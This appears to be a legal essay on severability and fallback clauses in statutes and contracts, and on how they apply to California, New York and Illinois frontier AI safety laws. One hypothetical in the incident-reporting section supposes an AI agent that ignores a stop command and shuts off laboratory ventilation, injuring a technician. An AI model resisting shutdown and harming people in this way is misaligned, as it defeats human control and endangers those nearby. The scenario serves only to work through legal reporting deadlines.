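A 2002 campaign finance law contains a backup definition of "electioneering communication", a type of political broadcast it regulates. The backup applies only if a "final judicial decision" holds the first definition constitutionally insufficient. The Supreme Court upheld the first definition in 2003, so the backup did not take effect.

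That trigger prevents one trial judge from changing the rules for a national election. It would have worked badly in the NetChoice litigation, where every ruling up to March 2026 concerned a preliminary injunction, so the judges had decided only that certain provisions were probably invalid. If a substitute for the reports had depended on a final decision, it would not have taken effect for years, while the state could not enforce the original.

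Baude also points out that a fallback clause can take effect either when a provision is unconstitutional or when a court finds that it is. Under the first wording, the substitute may have applied all along, and people may have broken a rule that nobody knew was in force. A penalty should therefore depend on a dated court order.

### The Kansas law that threatened court funding

Dorf contrasts substitutive fallbacks with coercive ones, whose consequences would be so bad that judges may uphold a law they would otherwise strike down. When he surveyed fallback laws in 2007, he found only one arguable example of a coercive fallback, so he worked mainly with invented ones, such as a cut in funding for Air Force parachutes if courts struck down a policy on gay service members.

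Fish dismissed the worry in a footnote. In his view, Congress may pass bad laws to punish judges as long as it stays within specific limits, such as the ban on cutting judges' pay, and "nothing in the Constitution protects any of the three branches from bullying". He also thought a legislature was unlikely to try this. If one did, it would almost certainly repeal the threat once a ruling had triggered it, because voters would blame the legislators.

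In 2014 the Kansas legislature took the power to choose chief district judges away from the state supreme court and gave it to the judges of each district. In 2015 it passed the courts' budget for the next two years with an inseverability clause. According to the ABA Journal's *Kansas governor signs law cutting off court funding if courts strike down*, the clause would withdraw the money if the courts stayed or struck down the 2014 law. Even a temporary order blocking the law could therefore have closed the courts.

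Dorf replied to Fish that politics will usually, but not always, prevent such clauses. He also pointed out that the Constitution does not expressly protect the states from bullying by Congress either, yet the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not use conditional funding to coerce them. Due process requires an impartial judge, and a judge who fears for the court's budget is not impartial.

Dorf's difficulty is that a legislature may generally cut court funding directly. He compares the clause to blackmail, in which someone threatens to do something they have a right to do. He also considers a threat in a statute worse than one in a speech, because legislators who have only made a speech must still vote for the cut after the ruling and face the political consequences. With a clause, they vote while it still seems that the cut may never happen.

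Baude largely agrees with Fish. In his view, judges have a duty to ignore lawful consequences, however unpleasant, so the threat has no legal effect. He would strike down a fallback only if the threatened measure was itself unconstitutional. This rule is simple, but it assumes that judges can disregard the closure of their own courts, which Dorf disputes.

A Kansas trial judge struck down the 2014 law in September 2015. That month, another court suspended the funding clause until 15 March 2016 at the state attorney general's request, according to a note from the Kansas Legislature. The state supreme court upheld the ruling against the 2014 law on 23 December. Legislators then repealed the clause, with a Senate vote of 39 to 1, and the governor approved the repeal on 8 February 2016, 47 days after the supreme court's ruling. They replaced it with an ordinary severability clause, according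 to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Judicial Branch Non-Severability Repeal; HB 2449* (2016).

Kansas had done what Fish thought unlikely, but he was right about the repeal. The threat did not change the result, but this is weak evidence that such threats are harmless, because the Kansas judges were defending their own supreme court's powers and had unusual reason to resist. No court decided whether the funding clause was valid.

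The 2014 law also had an inseverability clause, which the trial judge used to strike down the entire law because one section was invalid. Neither party challenged this use of the clause on appeal, so the supreme court did not review it and the whole law stayed void, according to a document from the Kansas Legislature (2016).

Inseverability clauses can also reward judges for upholding a law. *Are Inseverability Clauses Constitutional?* (Kameny, 2005) describes a state law that tied a pay rise for judges to a disputed increase in legislators' expenses. If a court struck down the increase, the judges would lose their rise. The challengers argued that this gave judges a personal interest in the result, but the court dismissed their case.

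A state can use the same device to discourage Congress from preempting its laws. Mikos suggests that a state could make its ban on recreational marijuana depend on the survival of its medical marijuana rules, so that a federal law preempting the rules would also end the ban. A state could try this with an AI law, but only if it had another rule that Congress wanted to keep.

### Backups that stand beside the original

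A backup provision can take effect before the rule it backs up fails. Bruhl (2026), in *Statutory Backups for Endangered Constitutional Rights*, studies statutes that duplicate a constitutional right in case the courts withdraw it. In 2022, for example, Congress passed the Respect for Marriage Act, which requires every state to recognise a same-sex marriage that was valid where it took place. It does not require states to perform such marriages, so it protects less than the current constitutional right does.

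Bruhl writes about rights that courts may abandon, not provisions that they may strike down, but the drafting choices are similar. A backup can spell out its content or borrow it by reference. If the reference follows later changes in its source, the backup can shrink along with the thing it is meant to replace, which defeats its purpose. This happened in 1980, when the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act as a restatement of the Fifteenth Amendment and then read the amendment narrowly, so the statute narrowed too. Congress had to rewrite that part. Bruhl recommends specific wording, a fixed reference, or a reference that can only expand, like the testing clause that accepts stricter rules but not looser ones.

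A broader backup provision is also more likely to exceed the legislature's powers. Bruhl therefore thinks limited backups resting on several different powers may survive better than one broad provision.

A backup of this kind does not need a trigger. A trigger can help win votes, because opponents who call a backup unnecessary have less reason to object if it applies only when it becomes necessary. But if the backup is already in force, courts may be able to decide a case under the statute without reaching the constitutional question, which a dormant backup does not allow. A legislature that is worried about one of its provisions can similarly enact a second, safer duty from the start, though people must then comply with both.

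### Drafting the parts, the remainder and the substitute

Suppose a state bill requires AI developers to publish a risk assessment for each new model (Section 4) and to report serious incidents to a regulator (Section 5). It gives them 60 days to correct a violation before they owe a penalty (Section 6). After the NetChoice rulings, the assessment requirement is the most vulnerable to a legal challenge, because it makes a company publish an opinion about its own product.

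The drafter should start by keeping the risky part physically separate. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that bankruptcy courts could not hear certain contract claims, and it struck down the rest of their jurisdiction too, partly because Congress had granted all of it in a single sentence. Fish thinks that two separate grants would have led to a different result. Cross-references deserve the same attention as sentences, since one of them brought down the Design Code's cure period. The state's Act might then continue:

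> *Separate duties.* Sections 4 and 5 impose separate duties. If a court holds one of them invalid or blocks its enforcement, the other stays in force. *Correction period.* Section 6 applies to every violation of this Act, whether or not Section 4 is in force. *Intended remainder.* The Legislature would have enacted Section 5 without Section 4, and without Section 6. *Substitute.* While a court order prevents the State from enforcing Section 4 against a developer, that developer must keep the results of its safety tests for five years and show them to the Department on request. The developer may ask a court to review a request before complying. *Return.* If the order ends and Section 4 is valid, Section 4 applies again to models released more than 60 days after the order ends.

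The substitute covers preliminary injunctions as well as final rulings. It applies to each developer separately because an order may protect only the companies that sued. It asks for existing records instead of opinions, which avoids the weakness of the original. Making the assessment confidential would probably not have fixed that weakness, because the company would still have had to write an opinion for the state.

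The sentence on the intended remainder answers California's third question. A court need not treat it as conclusive, but it is better evidence than the dates of committee amendments. Legislators should include it only if it is true. If some of them voted for the Act because of the correction period, an inseverability clause would reflect the bargain more accurately. That clause can be narrow. For example, it could suspend penalties while Section 6 is blocked but keep the duty to report incidents.

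If the Act exempts small developers, it should also state what happens if a court finds that the exemption makes a duty invalid. The drafter can either end the duty or extend it to small developers and give them time to prepare.

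## Severability in contracts and standard terms

When part of a statute is invalid, American courts ask whether the legislature would have passed the rest on its own. They took this test from contract law. Movsesian thinks it suits contracts better, because judges can discover what two parties intended more easily than what a legislature intended.

When part of a contract is invalid, a court can strike out the offending words, rewrite the term to make it lawful, or refuse to do either. If it refuses, the whole term fails, and sometimes the whole contract does. In a standard severability clause, the parties ask the court to strike out the offending words. Many parties also ask it to rewrite the term, but not every court will.

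### The American rule

The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* summarizes US contract law, and courts often follow it. Section 184 lets a court enforce the rest of a contract if the invalid part was not essential to the exchange, but only for a party that has not engaged in serious misconduct. Whether misconduct is serious depends on how important the violated policy is and how badly the contract violates it.

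The same section lets a court enforce part of a single term, but only for a party who obtained the term in good faith and through fair dealing. US courts are generally reluctant to rewrite terms. The main exception is bans on working for competitors, which some courts shorten.

A contract that divides into separate exchanges may avoid the problem. Movsesian describes a homeowner who agrees to pay an unlicensed plumber $1,000 for labour and $500 for materials. If a local rule forbids unlicensed plumbers from doing the work, a court might refuse to enforce the payment for labour but still enforce the payment for materials. A court would find it harder to separate the two if the contract set a single price of $1,500. A company that sells access to an AI model together with a dataset of doubtful legality should therefore price them separately.

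### Tillman v Egon Zehnder

English courts strike out contract wording but do not rewrite it. The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Tillman v Egon Zehnder Ltd* (2019). Tillman, a senior recruiter, had agreed not to "engage or be concerned or interested in" certain competing businesses for six months after leaving. She left in January 2017 and planned to join a competitor in May.

Tillman argued that the word "interested" would stop her from owning even one share in a competitor, and that this made the whole ban void, though she had no plans to buy shares. The firm conceded that a ban on small shareholdings went too far, but argued that the word did not cover them and that, if it did, a court could remove it. The High Court read the word narrowly and ordered her not to take the job. The Court of Appeal held that the word did cover small shareholdings, refused to remove it and cancelled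 the order.

The Supreme Court agreed with Tillman about the meaning but struck out "or interested" and restored the order. By then the six months had been over for nearly two years. Under its test, a court can remove part of a restriction on a former employee if two conditions are met:

- The court can delete the words without adding to or changing the rest. Lawyers call this the blue-pencil test.
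- The deletion would not cause a major change in the overall effect of all the restrictions that apply after the employee leaves. The employer has to show this.

Under the blue-pencil test, the result depends on how the drafter arranged the words. A court can cut a ban on trading "in Birmingham or within 100 miles" down to Birmingham, but not a ban on trading "within 100 miles of Birmingham". In a 1913 case, the House of Lords found a ban on working for competitors "within 25 miles of London" too wide. Deleting words could not fix it, so the whole ban failed. In his *Tillman* judgment, Lord Wilson accepted that the test can be arbitrary, but considered it a suitable brake on employers because they usually write these restrictions.

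Tillman's contract also had a repair clause. If a restriction went too far but would be valid with some words deleted, it was to apply "with such modifications as may be necessary to make it enforceable". The judges quoted this clause but did not rely on it when they removed the words. Lord Wilson said that a power to rewrite such restrictions would have to come from legislation, as it does in New Zealand. A clause providing for an English court to rewrite a restriction on an employee is therefore unlikely to have much effect.

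Near-synonyms add another risk, because deleting one may leave another with the same effect. The Court of Appeal thought that deleting "interested" was pointless because "concerned" also covered shareholders. The Supreme Court disagreed, but the firm had to offer to give up "concerned" as well. The phrase containing both words had been in standard forms for about a century. A drafter who writes "work for or advise" instead has fewer words to defend in court.

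### Where courts may not repair a term

EU consumer law is stricter. In 2007 Joaquín Calderón Camino borrowed €30,000 from a Spanish bank, Banesto, to buy a car. The ordinary interest rate was 7.95%, and the rate on late payments was 29%. After he missed seven monthly payments, the bank asked a court to order him to pay €29,381.95. The court, on its own initiative, found the 29% rate unfair and lowered it to 19%. A Spanish statute allowed judges to modify contracts in this way.

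In *Banco Español de Crédito, SA v Joaquín Calderón Camino* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law does not allow a statute that lets judges revise unfair terms. A national court must set an unfair term aside and leave the rest of the contract unchanged, if the contract can continue without the term. The Court reasoned that if judges revised unfair terms, businesses would still be tempted to use them, since the worst outcome would be a lawful version of the same term.

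The rule covers consumer contract terms that the parties did not negotiate individually, including most online terms for AI products. Choosing the law of a country outside the EU does not avoid the rule if the contract has a close connection with a member state. The Court later allowed a narrow exception in *Kásler* (2014). A judge may fill the gap with a default rule of national law if the whole contract would otherwise fail and leave the consumer worse off.

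German law applies a similar ban to standard terms, meaning terms that one party has written for repeated use and presents to the other. The law also protects businesses, though less than consumers. A court may not cut an excessive term down to what the law would have allowed. It can keep part of a term only if that part makes sense on its own. Under section 306 of the German Civil Code, the rest of the contract normally survives and statutory rules fill the gap.

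| Kind of term | Can a court delete words? | Can a court rewrite the term? |
|---|---|---|
| US contracts in general | Yes, if the invalid part is not essential | Rarely, except for bans on competition in some states |
| Restrictions on former employees in England | Yes, if the overall effect does not change much | No |
| Restrictions on former employees in Canada | Only trivial or technical wording | No |
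| Restraints of trade in New Zealand | Yes | Yes, under a statute |
| Unfair terms in EU consumer contracts | The court sets the unfair term aside | No, apart from the narrow exception |
| Standard terms in Germany | Yes, if the remainder makes sense on its own | No |

### "To the extent permitted by law"

Drafters often try to avoid these differences with a general phrase. One common version is "To the extent permitted by law, the Provider is not liable for any loss". The Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 licence uses another, under which an unenforceable provision is "reformed to the minimum extent necessary to make it enforceable".

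With either phrase, the drafter asks a court to enforce as much of the term as the law allows. This can work in a US state whose courts are willing to trim terms, but *Banco Español* forbids judges to reform an unfair term in an EU consumer contract. "To the extent permitted by law" does not solve the problem either, because consumers cannot tell from it which rights they have. German courts generally consider the phrase too unclear for standard terms.

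A broad disclaimer can therefore leave a provider worse off than a narrow one. If a German court strikes out the whole disclaimer, the ordinary rules on damages apply, which set no general cap. Writing a fallback into the contract, such as "if 29% is unfair, the rate is 19%", would probably fail too, because the bank would again risk nothing by asking for too much.

The words "to the extent" are not always a problem. CC0's fallback licence depends on them too, but it is much safer under German law because it only benefits the user.

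### The objection that severability rewards overreach

Lord Moulton made the classic objection in the 1913 London case. He thought it would set a very bad example if courts took a ban that an employer had deliberately made too broad and cut it down to the most the employer could lawfully have demanded. He said the real force of such a ban was "the terror and expense of litigation". Most employees would obey it without finding out whether it was valid.

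A rough calculation shows how strong the incentive is. Suppose 19% is the highest lawful rate on late payments, and 100 customers each owe €10,000 for a year. A bank that charges 19% collects €190,000. Another bank charges 29%, and ten customers challenge the rate:

- If courts reduce the rate to 19%, the bank collects 90 × €2,900 + 10 × €1,900 = €280,000.
- If courts strike out the rate, it collects 90 × €2,900 = €261,000.

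Leaving aside legal costs and ordinary interest, the higher rate stops being profitable only if at least 35 of the 100 customers challenge it. Refusing to repair the term therefore reduces the incentive but may not remove it. In *Banco Español* the Court of Justice of the European Union also held that national courts must be able to check for unfair terms even when the consumer has not objected, but this helps only in disputes that reach a court.

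In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) studied how common one-sided terms are in AI products. They combined a venture capital firm's list of the most visited AI websites with a law firm's list of products its clients wanted to track, which left 86 products after exclusions. Research assistants collected the terms between January and May 2025, and at least two of them coded each set by hand.

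| Term | Share of the 86 products |
|---|---|
| Excludes or limits warranties | 97.7% |
| Rules out some categories of damages | 96.5% |
| Lets one party change the terms without the other's consent | 96.5% |
| Rules out negligence claims | 84.9% |
| Fixes or caps damages | 83.7% |
| Requires arbitration | 54.7% |
| Bans class actions | 51.2% |

Some results were better for users than the authors expected. Arbitration clauses were less common than in an earlier study of other online terms, where 66% of companies had them. Most AI providers also let users keep whatever copyright exists in the outputs.

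These figures do not show how many of the terms are invalid, since US courts enforce many of them. Newman and Sawicki also did not count severability clauses. They argue that void terms still influence people. California has voided most bans on working for competitors since 1872, yet employers there kept using them, and research in the US has found that such bans affect workers even when they are unenforceable. Explaining the terms more clearly may not help. In one experiment, people shown unenforceable terms became more likely to believe in them.

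Newman and Sawicki therefore propose that lawmakers void certain one-sided terms and also penalise companies that keep using them, especially in combination. The penalty could be a fine, a presumption that the company is liable, or both. Unlike a ruling that a term is void, a fine could be imposed even if no customer sues.

### The drafter's reply

A drafter can reply that it is often unclear whether a term is invalid. A company that sells an AI product in forty countries cannot predict how every court will treat a cap on damages, particularly while the law on AI liability is unsettled. Without severability, one wrong guess could end the contract, including the parts that protect the customer.

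Severance can also help the weaker party directly. In an English case from the 1990s, a financial agent's contract let him keep receiving commission after he left only if he did not work for a competitor for a year. The company argued that he should get nothing, but the courts removed the condition and let him keep the commission.

This is a good defence of severability for uncertain terms, but it does not justify including a term that the company's lawyers know is void in the customer's country. A penalty could apply only to terms that a statute or final ruling has already made invalid there, with some time for companies to update their forms. Newman and Sawicki cite a California law that punishes employers only if they knowingly require workers to agree to an unlawful term.

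Drafters can also ask for less in the first place:

> *Liability.* The Provider's liability for each year is limited to the fees the Customer paid for that year. This limit does not apply to death or personal injury, or to harm that the Provider causes deliberately or through gross negligence. *Severability.* If a court finds part of this contract invalid, the other terms stay in force. The Provider will not ask a court to rewrite the invalid part.

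The provider gives up little by including the last sentence in countries where courts would refuse anyway, and elsewhere it is some evidence of fair dealing. The cap may still be too low for Germany, where courts also restrict limits on liability for breaking a contract's essential duties. For a free product, a cap based on fees would be zero. Of the 72 sets of terms with a cap or fixed amount, 41 combined the fees with a fixed sum. Newman and Sawicki suggest drafters may have feared a court would reject a cap of zero. Adobe's terms for its image generator, for example, cap liability at the greater of $100 and three months' fees.

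### When the whole should fail: GPLv3 section 12

Drafters sometimes prefer no deal to a partial one. Section 12 of GPLv3, the free software licence whose definitions avoid national copyright terms, bars people from distributing a program at all if they cannot do so while meeting both the licence's conditions and their other legal duties.

Suppose a company settles a patent dispute by promising to collect a royalty from everyone who receives its copies of a GPLv3 program. The licence forbids such a royalty, so under section 12 the company cannot distribute the program at all, though it can still run it and change its private copy. Without section 12, the company might argue that the settlement excuses it from the royalty condition and that it can keep distributing the program under the other conditions.

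Section 12 covers a person who cannot comply with a valid condition, whereas an ordinary inseverability clause takes effect when a court holds a term invalid. Section 12 does not clearly settle what happens if a court finds the condition itself unenforceable. GPLv3 treats its disclaimers differently. If local law does not give them full effect, section 17 directs courts to apply whatever local law comes closest to a complete waiver of liability. The licence therefore allows for a weaker disclaimer, but it does not let people distribute a program that is only partly free.

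An all-or-nothing clause suits a condition that is the main reason for granting the permission, provided that ending the permission does little harm to people who rely on the arrangement. The clause also works only if some other law restricts the recipient once the permission ends. Copyright does this for software but may not for model weights.

A contract that relies on its own promises should therefore link only the terms that belong together. Suppose a hospital gives an AI developer access to patient records on condition that the developer later deletes them:

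> *Linked terms.* The Developer may use the Records only while its duty to delete them is enforceable and it is legally free to perform that duty. If either condition fails, the right to use the Records ends. The Developer's duties to keep the Records secure and confidential continue.

If the whole contract failed instead, the developer would still have the records but might no longer have a contractual duty to protect them.

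## Frontier safety laws and company frameworks

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on the most capable AI models, and Congress or a federal court could override any of them. Under each law, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model.

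California's SB 53 came first and has applied since January 2026. Its definitions avoid questions about a model's intent. Governor Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that the bill lacked "adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned the Act with SB 53 and gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the first of these laws to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but the Illinois duties on frameworks and audits start a year later.

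### SB 53's clauses on federal law

The California Legislature's severability clause covers both "provisions" and "applications". If a court held that the duty to report incidents could not apply to a model built solely for a federal agency, the clause would keep the duty in force for every other model. The clause in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists only pieces of text, from clauses to sections, so a New York developer could argue that it does not cover such a case. The state would then have to rely on the courts' general approach to severability.

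Another SB 53 clause provides that the Act does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". This changes little, because the US Constitution already puts valid federal law above state law. The words "to the extent" may still help the state by encouraging a court to displace one duty and leave the others. The clause also applies without a court ruling, so a developer has to judge for itself whether a duty still applies, and it risks a penalty if it stops reporting and is wrong.

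The clause covers only preemption. If a court finds that a duty violates the First Amendment, it is applying the Constitution directly, and the severability clause governs what remains.

SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. This concession is larger because it lets the two parties remove a state duty by agreement. Otherwise, the developer would have to show that federal law protects the contract from state interference, and a federal agency's signature alone does not give a contract term that protection. If a defence contract forbids the developer to tell outsiders about any failure of the system, the developer probably need not report an incident involving that system to California.

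"Strictly" presumably means that nobody could obey both texts, so a term that merely allows the developer to keep failures confidential would not qualify. But a developer that dislikes the state duty can ask the agency for a stricter term, and the agency may have no reason to refuse. Neither New York's Act nor the Illinois General Assembly's bill as engrossed contains either of these clauses, so developers there depend on ordinary preemption law.

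A state that wants to keep California's concession could at least make its use visible:

> *Notice.* A developer that relies on federal law or a federal contract to omit something this Act requires must tell the Office within 10 days which duty it is omitting and which law or contract term prevents compliance. If the term is secret, the developer must identify the agency that can confirm it. A developer may not rely on a contract term that it proposed.

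The last sentence is hard to enforce, since contract drafts are rarely public. The duty to give notice could also fail if the federal law covers the whole subject.

SB 53 also overrides city and county rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers if those rules date from 2025 or later. If a court struck down the duties on developers but kept everything that can stand without them, the ban on local rules would survive. Cities and counties would remain unable to act even though the state rules meant to replace local ones were gone. A narrow inseverability clause would prevent this by ending the ban for any subject on which the state duty has been struck down.

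### Deemed compliance with a federal standard

A deemed-compliance clause treats meeting one set of rules as meeting another. All three states have one, in case the federal government creates its own system for reporting AI incidents. California's works in four steps:

1. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its reporting requirements must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
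2. A developer that wants to use the federal route declares this to the Office.
3. The developer then complies with SB 53's section on incident reporting to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If it misses the federal standard, it violates state law.
4. The arrangement ends when the developer withdraws its declaration or the Office revokes the designation. The Office must revoke it if the federal standard no longer qualifies.

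New York adopted almost the same steps in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), but there the federal route replaces only the duty to report incidents. The developer must also send the state a copy of each federal report at the same time, so New York still receives the information when its own form and deadline no longer apply. California's Office may receive no information, because a federal standard can qualify without requiring any report to the state.

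Section 17 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted text of SB 315, differs more:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the agency designate a federal standard? | No, it may | No, it may | Yes |
| What must the standard cover? | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, risk mitigation and independent audits |
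| What does meeting it satisfy? | The section on incident reporting | The duty to report incidents | The Act, "to the extent" that the developer meets the standard |
| Does the state get copies of federal reports? | Not necessarily | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Who can end the arrangement? | The developer or the agency | The developer or the agency | The developer |

The Illinois agency "shall" designate at least one federal standard, but there may be none that qualifies. A federal reporting rule without audits, for example, would not qualify. If no standard does, the agency would have a duty it cannot perform, and a developer could ask a court to decide what that means. The wording "shall designate any standard that qualifies" would have avoided the problem.

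It is also unclear how much of the Illinois Act the federal route replaces. Morrison Foerster reads the clause as covering the "corresponding requirements". That reading is sensible, but the statute does not contain the word "corresponding". A developer could argue that a qualifying federal rule also replaces the Act's whistleblower protection, even though the federal rule might not address whistleblowers. The state could reply that a developer meets the Act only "to the extent" that the federal rule covers the same subjects.

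The biggest gap in section 17 concerns what happens to a developer's protected status when the federal standard stops qualifying. The agency must update the guidance on its website, but the developer stays protected until it gives up that status. The state can argue that a standard removed from the website is no longer "designated." California and New York settled the point by specifying that the agency's revocation ends the protection.

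A state that makes missing a federal standard a breach of state law gains a backup for weak federal enforcement, unless Congress reserves enforcement to federal authorities. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* points out that the Illinois Attorney General might enforce federal requirements that the federal government chooses not to enforce.

California's deemed-compliance clause may borrow federal duties that SB 53's penalty section does not cover. That section applies only to large developers and lists specific failures, such as not reporting an incident or not following the company's own framework. If the federal standard also required a final report after 60 days, a developer that filed the first report on time but never filed the final one would violate SB 53, but it could argue that its failure is not on the list. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but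 they face no penalty under this section. The drafter of a deemed-compliance clause should check that the penalty clause covers the borrowed duties.

### One incident under three laws

Suppose a large developer offers a frontier model in all three states. On Monday 1 March 2027, an AI agent built on the model ignores a command to stop and shuts off the ventilation in a laboratory. A technician breathes in fumes and goes to hospital. The laboratory cuts the agent's power, which ends the danger.

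At noon on Tuesday 2 March, the developer's engineers find log entries that give them good reason to think they lost control of the model. They confirm it at noon on Friday 5 March.

Without a federal standard, Illinois requires a report within 72 hours of the developer learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The developer learned those facts at noon on Tuesday, so the deadline is noon on Friday. New York's 72 hours run from that moment "or" from the developer's determination that an incident has occurred. The developer made that determination at noon on Friday, which would move the deadline to noon on Monday 8 March. Because the "or" does not make clear which deadline applies, the developer should report by noon on Friday. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, so the deadline is 17 March if discovery happened on Tuesday and 20 March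 if it happened on Friday.

If the agent had still been running on Tuesday and could have killed someone, all three laws would also have required the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Suppose a federal rule requires reports to a federal agency within 72 hours of a reasonable belief, with the same 24-hour deadline for emergencies, but does not require audits. California and New York have designated the rule, and the developer has declared that it will use it in both states. The developer files the federal report by noon on Friday, sends a copy to New York, and needs no separate report for California. Illinois could not designate a rule without audits, so the developer must still report there separately.

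If the developer files everything on Monday 8 March, it breaks the law in all three states. It breaks California's law nine days before the state's own 15-day deadline could have expired, because its declaration replaced that deadline with a 72-hour one. It could withdraw the declaration on Monday and file a California report, but that probably would not undo the breach.

Finally, suppose the federal agency withdrew its rule on 15 February, and neither state has yet revoked its designation. One view is that a withdrawn rule imposes no duties, so the developer cannot comply with it and the state duties apply again. The developer might reply that the designated document still states a standard, which it met by sending the agency a report, even if the agency was no longer collecting them.

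| Situation on 2 March | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| No federal standard | 17 March, or 20 March if discovery came later | Noon on 5 March, to be safe | Noon on 5 March |
| Federal rule designated in California and New York | Federal report by noon on 5 March | Federal report and state copy by noon on 5 March | State report by noon on 5 March |
| Federal rule withdrawn, designations not revoked | Disputed. 17 March is safe if the state duty applies again | Disputed. Noon on 5 March is safe | State report by noon on 5 March |

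The dispute arises because California and New York require their agencies to revoke a designation but set no date for doing so. A declared trigger suits the question of equivalence, but repeal can be an automatic one:

> *End of designation.* A designation ends when the federal standard is repealed, suspended or stayed. It also ends 30 days after the Office announces that the standard no longer qualifies. *Pending incidents.* A developer that has not reported an incident when the designation ends must report it to the Office within the ordinary time limit or within 72 hours after the designation ends, whichever is later.

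### The challenges to Colorado's law

The first federal intervention against a state AI law was not based on preemption, so none of these clauses would have helped much. That law, Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024 and regulated "algorithmic discrimination" by systems used for decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring. Governor Polis signed it "with reservations", and legislators delayed its start from February to 30 June 2026 after failing to agree on changes, according to KYGO.

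xAI, the developer of the Grok model, sued on 9 April 2026. As National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) summarises the claims, xAI relied on free speech, due process, equal protection and the constitutional limits on state burdens on interstate commerce. It argued that the law would force developers to change their models' answers to suit the state's views.

The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that this was the department's first intervention in a challenge to a state's AI rules. According to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), the department argued that the law violated equal protection by compelling developers to discriminate on the basis of protected characteristics and by permitting discrimination that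 aimed to promote diversity.

The complaint about permission concerned an exemption, so a court that accepted only that complaint could have removed the exemption and kept the rest of the law, as the Supreme Court did with the exemption for debt collectors' automated calls.

The court did not rule on that question. On 27 April a magistrate judge paused enforcement at the joint request of xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, who expected legislators to replace or amend the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. The state may not penalise violations that occur before the court decides on a preliminary injunction or within 14 days after the decision. xAI has 28 days after new rules or legislation are adopted to seek that injunction or amend its complaint (HR Dive, 2026).

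The order's trigger has no long-stop date. If xAI amends its complaint without seeking an injunction, there may be no decision to start the 14 days. Adding "or on 1 March 2027, whichever is earlier" would have fixed that, although the parties may have wanted an open-ended pause.

On 14 May Colorado replaced the law with SB 26-189, which McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* calls a significantly scaled-back version. Developers must comply from 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). In October, Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reported that enforcement was still suspended and that the attorney general would hold a hearing on proposed rules on 26 October. The challengers therefore got much of what they wanted without a ruling that the old law was invalid, and a severability clause cannot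 stop a legislature from replacing a law.

In July 2026, a Trump administration proposal against state AI laws named the old law even though it had been repealed, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). A text that adopts or attacks a particular statute by name should also state whether it covers any statute that replaces it.

### Other suits and the preemption bills

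xAI's other main target is closer to SB 53. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compels speech and reveals trade secrets. The trial court refused an injunction, and the case was before the Ninth Circuit in April 2026, as Cooper and colleagues report.

A ruling in xAI's favor could threaten SB 53's requirements to publish a framework and, for each new model, a summary of risk assessments. The summaries are at greater risk because the Ninth Circuit has blocked California's requirement that online services write reports on risks to children. SB 53's incident reports look safer because they are short, factual and exempt from public records requests.

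One sentence of SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. If a court objected only to publication, it could delete that requirement, and the sentence would still require the developer to write a framework and comply with it. But the Act does not require developers to send the state an unpublished framework, so officials might not know what the developer had committed to do. A fallback provision requiring confidential delivery to the Attorney General would fill that gap, although a developer could still object to having to write the document.

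Courts can also refuse to block a law without deciding whether it is valid. In July 2026 xAI sued over a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create realistic nude images of people. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the court refused to block the law mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months and applied three days before the law took effect. xAI has appealed. A developer cannot treat such a ruling as proof that a similar law elsewhere is valid.

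Congress could make many of these disputes irrelevant by preempting state AI laws. Barnes & Thornburg links the Colorado intervention to a December 2025 executive order, which set up an AI Litigation Task Force, and to a March 2026 National AI Legislative Framework. Neither is an act of Congress, and by November 2026 Congress had passed no general preemption of state AI laws. The wording of any such law was still in dispute. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October) reported that a draft Anthropic had circulated in Congress would override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this part was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

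How much of SB 53 survived would depend on the exact wording of the federal law. A law that displaced state rules on "catastrophic risk from frontier models" would remove most of the Act, while one that displaced only "requirements for incident reporting" would leave the frameworks in place. The deemed-compliance clauses would help only if Congress created a federal standard and let the state laws continue beside it. If Congress removed the state duties without replacing them, a developer would have no duty left to satisfy by other means.

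### When a company's own framework binds it

For now, state law gives company frameworks a legal force they previously lacked. Under SB 53, a large developer that does not comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York allows up to $3 million for a repeat violation. An attorney general can therefore enforce sentences that a company wrote as statements of intent, including any fallback clause.

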